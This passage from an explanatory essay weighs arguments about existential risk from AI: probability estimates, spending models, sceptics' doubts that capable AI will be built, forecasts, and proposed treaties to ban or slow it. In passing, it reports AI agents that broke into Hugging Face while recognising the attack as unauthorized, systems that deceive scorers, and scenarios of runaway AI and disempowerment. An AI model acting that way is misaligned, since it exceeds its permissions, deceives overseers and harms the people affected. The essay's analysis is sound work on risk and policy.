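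Rob Bensinger, who also takes part in that discussion, objects more fundamentally that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that there will be no such catastrophe by 2070, which he thinks is far too much. He asks what evidence would have persuaded Carlsmith if the catastrophe really were coming. But Bensinger also answers his own objection by pointing out that someone about to draw a ball from an urn with 17 colours can be confident that it will not be magenta without knowing much about the urn. Whether this comparison helps depends on whether catastrophe is one outcome among many or the usual result of building such systems. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* is closer to the second view, and argues that Carlsmith should have asked how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of how it could avoid a series of steps towards disaster.

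The superforecasters' answers give the objection some support. Their medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their estimate for the whole chain was 1%. Part of this gap may be a statistical artifact, since the medians for different questions can come from different people. Even so, a fivefold difference is a reason not to trust the product to within a few percentage points.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns of the opposite error, in which listing alternative routes to an event can make it seem too likely. Ten independent routes to catastrophe with a 5% chance each give about a 40% chance of catastrophe. If the true chance of each is 1%, the overall chance is less than 10%. A disjunctive argument therefore still needs an accurate estimate for each route.

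### How low is low enough to ignore

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. With about eight billion people alive today, a 5% risk of extinction amounts to 400 million expected deaths, a 1% risk to 80 million, and a one-in-a-million risk to 8,000. A project that reduced the risk from 5% to 4.9% would save eight million lives in expectation. By this standard, a danger can deserve attention even if it will probably never happen.

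Critics sometimes reply that such reasoning would let anyone justify anything by inventing a sufficiently terrible disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, a name that comes from Yudkowsky. In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a much larger reward. Pascal does not believe him, so the mugger keeps increasing the reward. If Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that the man will keep his word, a reward worth more than a quadrillion wallets makes handing over his wallet look like a good bet. Most people conclude that something is wrong with this reasoning, and some philosophers respond that we should ignore sufficiently tiny probabilities.

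A few per cent is not a tiny probability in this sense. Carlsmith's original total is one in twenty, and the superforecasters' is one in a hundred. McAleese, using figures from Ord, puts the existential risk from all natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century, and from asteroids alone at about one in a million. Carlsmith's total is about 500 times the figure for all natural causes. A rule of ignoring anything less likely than one in a million would therefore not weaken the case for worrying about AI. The stakes do not have to be astronomical either, since the calculation above counts only people already alive.

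The comparison with the mugger works better against some individual donations. Suppose a billion dollars of research would lower the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, with the effect spread evenly across the money. A donor who gave $1,000 would then lower the risk by only one part in ten billion, although the expected benefit would still be 0.8 of a life. But individual voters and taxpayers also have very small effects, and they can still achieve something together. A more serious objection is that the research might not lower the risk by even a hundredth of a percentage point.

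### Jones's model of how much to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the economist Charles Jones, starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its annual output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

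Jones also uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. American estimates are around $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over 20 years, this would be about 5% of output a year.

These figures would be the right budget only if the money removed the whole risk. In Jones's model, the amount worth spending therefore depends on how large the risk is, how highly people value their lives, and how much each dollar reduces the risk. He finds that spending at least 1% of output a year can be justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

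The third quantity is the hardest to know. If output is $90,000 per person, spending 1% of it on safety research each year for 20 years costs $18,000 per person. With a life valued at $10 million, the spending breaks even if it lowers the risk of death by 0.18 percentage points. That is a modest target if the risk starts at 5% and the research works reasonably well. If the research achieves nothing, the best amount to spend on it is zero, even if the risk is high.

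The less likely someone thinks very capable AI is, the more the programme must reduce the risk from it to justify its cost. Someone who gives such AI only a 10% chance of being built would need the programme to lower that risk by 1.8 percentage points in the worlds where it exists. The money could still be well spent, but the programme would have to be ten times as effective as it would if such AI were certain to be built. A calculation based on the value of a statistical life also counts only deaths, so another measure would be needed to put a price on disempowerment that left everyone alive.

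### Whether the probabilities are reliable enough to use

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the probability estimates that such calculations start from. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from observations and the laws of motion. Forecasters of extinction from AI have no past cases and no well-tested theory of how it would happen, so they have to rely on their own judgement.

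A good record on other questions does not solve this problem, because it is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill with very rare events. Suppose a forecaster says 1% for events whose real chance is 0.01%. A common scoring method penalizes each forecast by the square of its error, so the penalty for a completely wrong forecast is one point. On average, this hundredfold exaggeration would add about a ten-thousandth of a point per question. That would hardly affect the forecaster's ranking, but it would greatly change Jones's recommended budget.

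There are good reasons to treat the estimates with caution. Carlsmith says his central figure moves between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also admits that most people he discusses the subject with were already worried about it. McAleese cites two older surveys of experts, one with an average estimate of 18% and the other with a median of 5%.

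The superforecasters are not clearly a better guide. They gave an 80% chance that Carlsmith's dangerous systems would be feasible by 2070 but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. Carlsmith notes that the two definitions differ, so the answers are technically compatible, but he wonders whether the differences justify such a gap. The superforecasters gave the sixth premise a 40% chance, but Carlsmith considers it largely a question of ethics, where skill at forecasting may not help. If they had given it 95%, as he did, the product of their medians would have more than doubled.

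This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that nobody should treat 5% as a measurement, but it does not show that the risk is small. If forecasters cannot tell 1% from 40%, they have no good grounds for insisting on 0.001% either. Carlsmith makes the related point that people's actions are bets about the future whether or not they write down a forecast. A government that does nothing is betting that the danger is small or that nothing it could do would help.

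Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and do some good even if the existential risk is negligible, such as better security at AI companies, which also protects against ordinary crime. This is a sound way to choose precautions that require little sacrifice. It helps less with a worldwide ban on very capable AI, which would give up large benefits and might be worthwhile only if the danger is substantial. Anyone deciding for or against such a ban has to judge how likely a catastrophe is, even if they refuse to express it as a number.

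### How much is at stake

Some advocates add the value of all future generations to the calculation. If humanity could last for millions of years, preventing extinction would protect far more lives than those of the eight billion people alive today, and even a tiny reduction in risk would seem to outweigh almost anything else. This brings the argument much closer to Pascal's mugging, because an enormous reward now makes up for a tiny probability.

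Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2023) that these estimates of the value at stake are inflated, partly because they neglect the dangers humanity would still face later. If humanity survives AI this century, something else could wipe it out in the next, so preventing one catastrophe does not guarantee millions of years of survival.

Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. It can then expect to survive (1 − r) ÷ r centuries, counting this one. If r is 20%, that is four centuries, and eliminating this century's risk, but not later risks, would raise it to five. If r is 1 in 10,000, humanity can expect 9,999 centuries, and eliminating this century's risk would again add exactly one. An extra century is worth a great deal, but not an astronomical amount.

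The result changes if the danger is temporary. McAleese distinguishes risks that accumulate as long as humanity is exposed to them, such as asteroid strikes, from risks that come with a single event. He places superintelligence in the second group and thinks an aligned one could eliminate most other dangers. If he is right, surviving the arrival of superintelligence might secure a very long future, and the larger estimates could be justified. But this argument requires a far more capable and better-behaved AI than the case for existential risk does, and those who rely on it have to defend that additional claim. Jones's result does not depend on it, because he can leave out future generations.

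## Doubting that very capable AI will be built

Anyone certain that nobody will ever build very capable AI has no reason to fear it, however dangerous it would be. Sceptics about its arrival usually make several different claims. Some think the idea of superintelligence makes no sense. Others accept the idea but think that human-level AI is impossible, that today's methods will not produce it, or that it will arrive but take decades to change society. A proof that human-level AI is impossible would rule it out permanently, but a critic of today's methods could still expect a different method to succeed in twenty years.

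### Whether the idea of superintelligence makes sense

Cappelen and colleagues discuss the objection that nobody can rank minds by overall intelligence. Intelligence includes learning, reasoning, language and creativity, and these abilities may not add up to a single quantity. If one system is better at mathematics and another at languages, there may be no fact about which is more intelligent. AI could then beat people at one task after another without becoming more intelligent overall than they are.

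But Bostrom's definition doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. An athlete who wins all ten events of a decathlon is the better decathlete under any scoring system, and an AI that outperformed the best humans in practically every intellectual field would likewise be more intelligent on any scale. Bostrom also points out that a mind could have exactly the thoughts a person has, but a trillion times faster. It would get through more than 30,000 years of human thinking in a second.

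The objection is stronger against formulas that treat intelligence as a number that grows at some rate. It does little to weaken the case for existential risk, because the danger comes from particular abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and military planning, and from how many systems have them.

### Whether human-level AI is impossible

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher. Their book first appeared in 2023, and Landgrebe and Smith (2025) keep the same core argument in the second edition. In simplified form, it runs as follows:

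1. AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to a human's.
2. The only way to engineer such intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the brain and nervous system form a complex system.

They conclude that AGI is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, and that engineers will never build a machine that matches even the general intelligence of a crow. They argue that overcoming the obstacle would take a mathematical discovery more far-reaching than calculus. Simon (2023), reviewing the book, calls the claim about modelling complex systems the linchpin of the argument.

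In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist at Smith's university, disputes the second and fourth steps. Against the second, he distinguishes emulating a system (copying its inner workings) from simulating it (producing the same results by any method). AI researchers mostly need only the results. Against the fourth, he notes that Landgrebe and Smith write of "known" and "available" kinds of mathematical model. To show that AGI is impossible, and not just beyond present mathematics, they would have to rule out every other kind, and he finds no proof that does so.

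He also asks why the model would have to be perfect. A self-driving car would be useful if it had fewer serious accidents than human drivers do. Weather simulations support his point, because they keep producing realistic storms long after their forecasts stop being accurate. Similarly, an AI could hold a sensible conversation without being able to predict what any particular person would say.

Landgrebe and Smith think machines will never master human language. This is harder to believe after experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which an AI out-persuaded elite debaters, although arguing fluently for 14 minutes may fall short of what Landgrebe and Smith mean by mastery. Their title is also stronger than their argument supports. They think a runaway AI would need human help early on, and that only an AGI could talk people into giving it. But Critch and Krueger's virus needs no conversation,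 and a dictator with obedient machines would himself supply the intelligence they lack.

### A proof about learning from examples

A second impossibility argument concerns the way companies build AI, which is to train it on examples of human behaviour. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to prove that producing human-like AI in this way is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish. They conclude that any AI systems companies build in the short run are "at best decoys".

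In their proof, van Rooij and colleagues set an imaginary engineer an easy target. She receives examples of situations paired with what people did in them, and must find a program of limited size that responds acceptably to new situations somewhat more often than chance. If 5 of 100 possible responses are acceptable, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and the program has to beat that only by a modest margin. They argue that a method for finding such a program could also solve a problem that computer scientists regard as intractable, which is to decide whether a short program can predict a set of data perfectly or whether no short program can do noticeably better than tossing a coin.

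In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds a flaw in the link between the two problems. The known hard problem allows any data that a computer could efficiently generate, including data scrambled by a code that nobody can reverse. Human behaviour is much more regular. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves. A learning method could fail on scrambled data and still work on data about people, so the difficulty of the first problem does not show that the second is difficult.

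Guerzhoy shows how much the flaw matters by applying the same proof to an easy task. If the proof were sound, computers also couldn't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, but they can. The proof establishes only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew. Guerzhoy does not claim that human behaviour is learnable. He thinks a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" exactly and allow for learning systems whose design happens to suit the task.

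Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a more modest theorem in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. They show that a system with both properties can't always match human reasoning, because it will fail to solve some problems that people can solve easily. Human-level AI is still possible if it sometimes makes mistakes, as people do, or if people don't assume that it is accurate. But a highly capable system that people can't safely trust would still concern anyone worried about control.

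### Whether today's methods will get there

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, said in a September 2026 lecture that large language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* reports that he describes them as systems with a gigantic memory that do not invent new solutions.

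He supports this with a comparison between a language model and a small child. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh* gives his figures. A typical model learns from about 20 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of roughly three bytes each:

20 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second:

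16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

The child has therefore taken in at least as much data as the model, nearly all of it about the physical world. LeCun concludes that text alone can't teach a machine how that world works. Developers may also be running out of text. Xataka cites an Epoch AI estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of good-quality public text, and that developers could use them up between 2026 and 2032.

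The comparison is weaker than it looks because a byte of vision generally carries less information than a byte of text. Most of what a child sees in one second is almost identical to what she saw the second before, while a page of a physics textbook summarizes centuries of observation. Blind children receive only a small fraction of this data and still grow up to understand the physical world. Developers can also train models on pictures, video and problems whose answers a computer can check, so a shortage of text need not stop them.

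LeCun's alternative is a design called JEPA, which is meant to build an internal model of its surroundings instead of predicting the next word. His new company, AMI Labs, exists to pursue such ideas. If he is right about language models and his own approach succeeds, very capable AI will still be built, but with a different design.

LeCun's lack of concern about extinction must therefore rest on something besides his doubts about language models. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he blames incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in on poor oversight and badly designed barriers, and considers them "totally preventable". He is claiming that people can control capable AI, and he would need to defend that claim even if everyone agreed about language models. He also says the agents were doing exactly what OpenAI had asked,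 although METR found that they often recognized the attack as unauthorized.

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, has criticized neural networks for more than two decades. He thinks AGI will require abandoning language models and starting again, perhaps with "neurosymbolic" AI, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?* Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he claims more narrowly that language models will not reach AGI without symbolic techniques, which he says the big AI companies have quietly begun to use.

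There is some evidence for this. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the code of its programming assistant, Claude Code. The code was more than 500,000 lines of conventional software around the language model, which carries out the model's requests and controls what information it receives. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) cites a university study estimating that 98.4% of the code is infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model requests an action and the program performs it.

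A count of lines doesn't show which part does the difficult thinking. But if Marcus is right that companies have already adopted hybrid methods, his doubts about pure language models offer little reassurance about what those companies will build next. Cappelen and colleagues similarly argue that objections to scaling, such as the claim that planning will never emerge from larger models, may bear on the next few decades but much less on the next few thousand years. In PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026), Marcus himself calls for more than the companies' own promises, despite his doubts about the technology.

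### Whether AI will spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of numerical risk estimates, offer a different kind of scepticism in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as gradually. After a method is invented, companies must turn it into products, and then people and organizations must learn to use them and rearrange their work. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around it. Where mistakes can kill, as in medicine, regulators and fear of lawsuits slow adoption further.

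Asianet Newsable's *Gary Marcus Warns OpenAI Could Become ‘WeWork Of AI’* reports that Marcus cited a Bank of England study of about 10,000 decision-makers that found limited productivity gains from AI so far. However, early gains from electricity were also small, so the finding is as consistent with a slow transformation as with none.

Slow adoption protects well against dangers that depend on AI running the economy, such as a sudden failure of automated armies and power grids. It protects less well against a system that is dangerous before anyone buys it. For example, most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI had not released. Criminals and plotters also don't wait for a regulator's approval. Gradual disempowerment could happen at the pace Narayanan and Kapoor expect, through a series of purchases that are each sensible on their own.

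They answer that capability is different from power. People decide what an AI may do and what it has access to, and they can use the decades of slow adoption to improve their safeguards. This is a serious argument that people will keep control of very capable AI, but not that such AI will never exist, so it supports the survival story of oversight.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of AGI are hard to compare because forecasters are predicting different things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that used a demanding definition of AGI. The AI must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers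 in 2023, and the forecasting site Metaculus collects predictions continuously.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most panellists agree that AGI, as defined above, exists | 80% chance before 2100; if it happens, 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if it happens, 2047 |
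| AI Impacts, tasks | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2116 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "weakly general" AI | One system passes a short list of tests, mostly of language and mathematics | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "general" AI | One system passes harder tests, including a long interrogation and assembling a model car | October 2032 |

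The year 2050 in the first row is a median that assumes AGI arrives this century. The median expert considers that 80% likely, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%. The experts' other conditional figures, 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, become roughly 20% and 60%. These results are approximate because they are products of medians.

The question is also about what most panellists will agree on, and that agreement could come after the event if they disagree about whether a system qualifies. According to discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the same panel, the institute revised an earlier report after critics, including titotal, found an error in how it had treated a question of this kind.

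The two answers from AI Impacts' survey differ by 69 years, although a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Researchers evidently answered nearly the same question differently because of its wording, which is reason enough to distrust the precise years.

Another reason is that recent progress has been faster than forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and members of the public to forecast the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would take. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3 hours among the public. While the survey was open, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that every group has shortened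 its estimates in recent years and that none seems especially reliable.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of the experts' forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so the median does not show how widely opinion ranges.

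Results in mathematics show how quickly AI can improve on a hard test. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems compiled by Epoch AI. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. Epoch had found errors in many of the original problems, but the corrections cannot account for most of the rise.

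Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that success on individual tasks, even open problems in mathematics, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. He is right, since Tier 4 problems have definite answers, while an engineer running a factory has to decide which problems matter and deal with results that take months to appear. But anyone who had cited research mathematics as something AI could not do should now be less confident about the next task they say it cannot do.

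### Which combinations of belief hold together

A person can consistently expect neither great benefits nor great danger from AI. LeCun dismisses as nonsense Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's idea of a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. If LeCun is right, no such system will exist to cure most diseases or overthrow anyone. Landgrebe and Smith are also consistent in expecting useful products from limited AI while thinking that much of the money now spent on more ambitious systems may be wasted.

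It is harder to expect great benefits from AI while seeing no danger in it. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel give, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will have at least as much impact as agriculture had. An AI that changed the economy that much would presumably write most software, manage companies and negotiate contracts. These jobs require planning, persuasion and knowledge of computer systems, which an AI would also need to take over. In biology, an AI that understood how viruses evade the immune system could help design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus.

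Someone who expects these benefits can still deny the danger by explaining why AI would bring the benefits without the danger. Most of the benefits could come from specialized tools that don't make their own plans, people could keep the final say over anything important, or the systems could simply not aim to harm anyone. Each of these could be true, but they concern how people will design and use AI, so doubts about whether it will become capable don't support them.

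If very capable AI is far away, the risk is delayed but not removed. A well-known comparison likens worrying about such AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the reply that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies are spending enormous sums on more capable AI. A closer parallel would be planning to settle Mars without considering what the settlers would breathe.

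The computer scientist Michael Littman offers a better argument for waiting. He compares safety work on AGI to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Early designs could be useless if the eventual technology is very different. But the comparison was more persuasive when he made it in 2015 than it is now, because researchers can already study systems that deceive scorers and break into networks. Safety measures may also take so long to develop that work on them would have to start now even if AGI is far off.

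None of these doubts is enough by itself to make the risk negligible. The table lists what else each sceptic would have to believe.

| Doubt | What else would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is an incoherent idea | AI cannot threaten humanity through speed, numbers or superiority at particular tasks |
| Human-level AI is impossible | AI below human level cannot cause a catastrophe either, on its own or in human hands |
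| Today's methods will not get there | No later method or combination of methods will |
| AI will spread slowly | No system is dangerous before people adopt it widely, and people keep control afterwards |
| Very capable AI is far away | People will use the extra time to make it safe, or will decide not to build it |

Cappelen and colleagues count a technical plateau as a survival story only if AI stays too weak to destroy humanity even when terrorists use it.

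To dismiss the risk, a sceptic also has to be very sure of the argument. If very capable AI is impossible, it can't cause a catastrophe, but a reader can't be certain that a proof of its impossibility is sound. Suppose she is 90% confident in Landgrebe and Smith's argument, and thinks that if they are wrong, there is an 80% chance that someone will eventually build very capable AI. Her probability that it will be built should then be 8%. If she also thinks such AI would have a 25% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, her estimate of the risk is 2%, twice the superforecasters' figure for Carlsmith's argument.

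## Preventing very capable AI from being built

Supporters of a ban want to stop anyone from building very capable AI. This would make the premise about capability false, as sceptics think it already is.

Critics can object that the case for a ban is incoherent. They can argue that a ban would be futile if very capable AI is inevitable, and that if a ban could stop such AI, the AI was never as probable as the ban's supporters claimed.

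### Whether it makes sense to ban something nearly certain

The contradiction disappears once the probability comes with a condition. A dentist can tell a patient that she will almost certainly lose an infected tooth if she leaves it alone, and then save the tooth by treating it. Similarly, someone might think there is a 95% chance of very capable AI if governments do not ban it and a 20% chance if they do. The overall probability then depends on how likely a ban is:

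P(built) = P(ban) × 20% + P(no ban) × 95%

With a 10% chance of a ban, this comes to 87.5%. With a 60% chance, it comes to 50%.

Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that, "absent defeaters", superintelligence will probably arrive within centuries. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, and his examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war might set technology back, or people might decide that superintelligence would be bad and stop the research.

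The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that the phrase meant absent anything that might get in the way. On that reading, Chalmers's prediction of superintelligence would be empty, because any obstacle would count as an exception. But his written definition is narrower and excludes limits on the capacity to create superintelligence. If intelligence had a ceiling close to the human level, or if each improvement were much smaller than the last, his argument would be wrong. His definition therefore separates technical sceptics, who say that people lack this capacity, from supporters of a ban, who want people not to use it.

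Chalmers thought that if anything stopped superintelligence, it would most likely be a lack of motivation to build it or a motivation to prevent it, but he doubted that active prevention could succeed indefinitely. Prinz (2013) reads him as saying that superintelligence is likely but not quite inevitable.

The critics' objection is partly right, because the reasons for expecting very capable AI without a ban may also be reasons for expecting a ban to fail. Someone who puts the chance of such AI without a ban at 95% because rival governments will let nothing stop them should doubt that those governments would agree to a ban or obey it. If the chance under a ban is 80% instead of 20%, even a 60% chance of a ban lowers the overall probability only to 86%. A ban looks more promising to someone whose 95% rests on what a few companies can do with enormous data centres, because governments could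 find and stop such projects.

It would also be hard to show that a successful ban had prevented anything. If nobody has built very capable AI by 2100, sceptics will be able to say that it was impossible all along.

### What the proposals would prohibit

In October 2025 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the organizers' own polling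 found that 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. But people who agree with the statement might not accept the inspections and restrictions that would enforce a ban.

The statement leaves open who would judge whether a consensus exists and how anyone would recognize superintelligence before building it. Its introduction describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A ban based on that description would not cover the hundreds of millions of roughly human-level AI copies that Karnofsky worries about.

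Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a much more detailed ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would limit the total number of calculations that developers may use to train a model.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
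|---|---|
| Fewer than 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Inspectors must approve and monitor the training |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |

Frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and come from a few suppliers. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, and inspectors would track new ones. Nobody would be allowed to keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, about $500,000 worth in 2025, outside a monitored site. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 calculations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 calculations and about four years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. Someone with 16 chips could therefore train a small model in secret, but would need years of uninterrupted work to train one above the limit.

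That upper limit is low enough that no one could train a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train. People could keep using existing models.

Limits on computing would not be enough by themselves, because better algorithms let developers achieve the same results with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 calculations would match what one of 10^24 achieves today, and it would need no approval. A single discovery can also save years. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the necessary calculations by a factor of about seven. The treaty would therefore prohibit research that advances general AI. Scher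 and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, and propose checking compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

If a country refused to join or broke the rules, the others would start with export controls and sanctions, and could then disrupt its AI projects. The restrictions would last until alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and an established consensus held that their methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions open, and expect that the ban might last for decades.

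Others have made similar suggestions. The draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. The new agency could lower the limit on computing as algorithms improved, and chips would report their use to it directly.

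Scher and colleagues believe their treaty could prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, though they admit the political will does not exist. Delay would make the treaty less effective because it controls the training of new models. Once existing models can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would also have to control how people use them. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic suggests that models are getting closer to that level.

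### Calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they say the world lacks the tools to slow frontier AI deliberately and ask the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They write that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they do not ask anyone to stop or pause. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* supports the request and describes it as preparation for later coordination. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in the same month that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI.

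Slowing AI development would only delay very capable AI, so the premise about capability would still hold. The benefit would depend on what people do with the extra time. A slowdown would mostly use the same tools as a ban, however, since both require governments to know who is training which systems.

Governments have limited who can use some models that companies have already built. Fortune reported that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, a legal paper by Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), finds that existing laws deal with separate problems such as privacy and consumer safety. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" to people but does not directly address extinction.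 In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that was partly about catastrophic risk.

### Why a ban is hard to agree on

Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to a ban. People do not agree that AI is an existential threat, they are strongly tempted to build it, and they are racing each other to do so.

To illustrate the lack of agreement, Cappelen and colleagues quote a 2024 interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that there was no emergency, only a line on a graph that "weirdos like me believe in". But in July 2026 Axios reported that the heads of American AI companies increasingly think a slowdown may soon be necessary, and that none of them can risk slowing down alone. Even if the companies agreed, governments and the public would still need convincing.

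The temptation to build very capable AI comes partly from money and partly from engineers' enjoyment of the work. It grows as hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on AI, because giving up the next version becomes harder.

The race is a problem even for people who agree about the danger. Suppose that building very capable AI gives a country 6 units of benefit but creates a danger equivalent to 4 units of harm for every country, including the one that builds it. The table shows the result for one country.

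| | Its rival stops | Its rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| It stops | 0 | −4 |
| It continues | 2 | −2 |

The country gains 2 units by continuing, whatever its rival does. So both continue and end up at −2, although they would have been better off if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Inspections and penalties can change the result. If a country that broke a treaty had a 50% chance of getting caught and would then lose 5 units, its expected penalty would be 2.5 units, more than the 2 it would gain by cheating. This is why Scher and colleagues devote so much of their treaty to finding chips.

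Persuading governments of the danger would also weaken the race, but only if all the leading ones were persuaded. A government that expected its own country to lose 7 units by continuing would stop even if its rival did not. No government would have reason to race to build something it believed would certainly kill its builders. However, a government that expects AI to be very powerful may see a larger prize as well as a larger danger.

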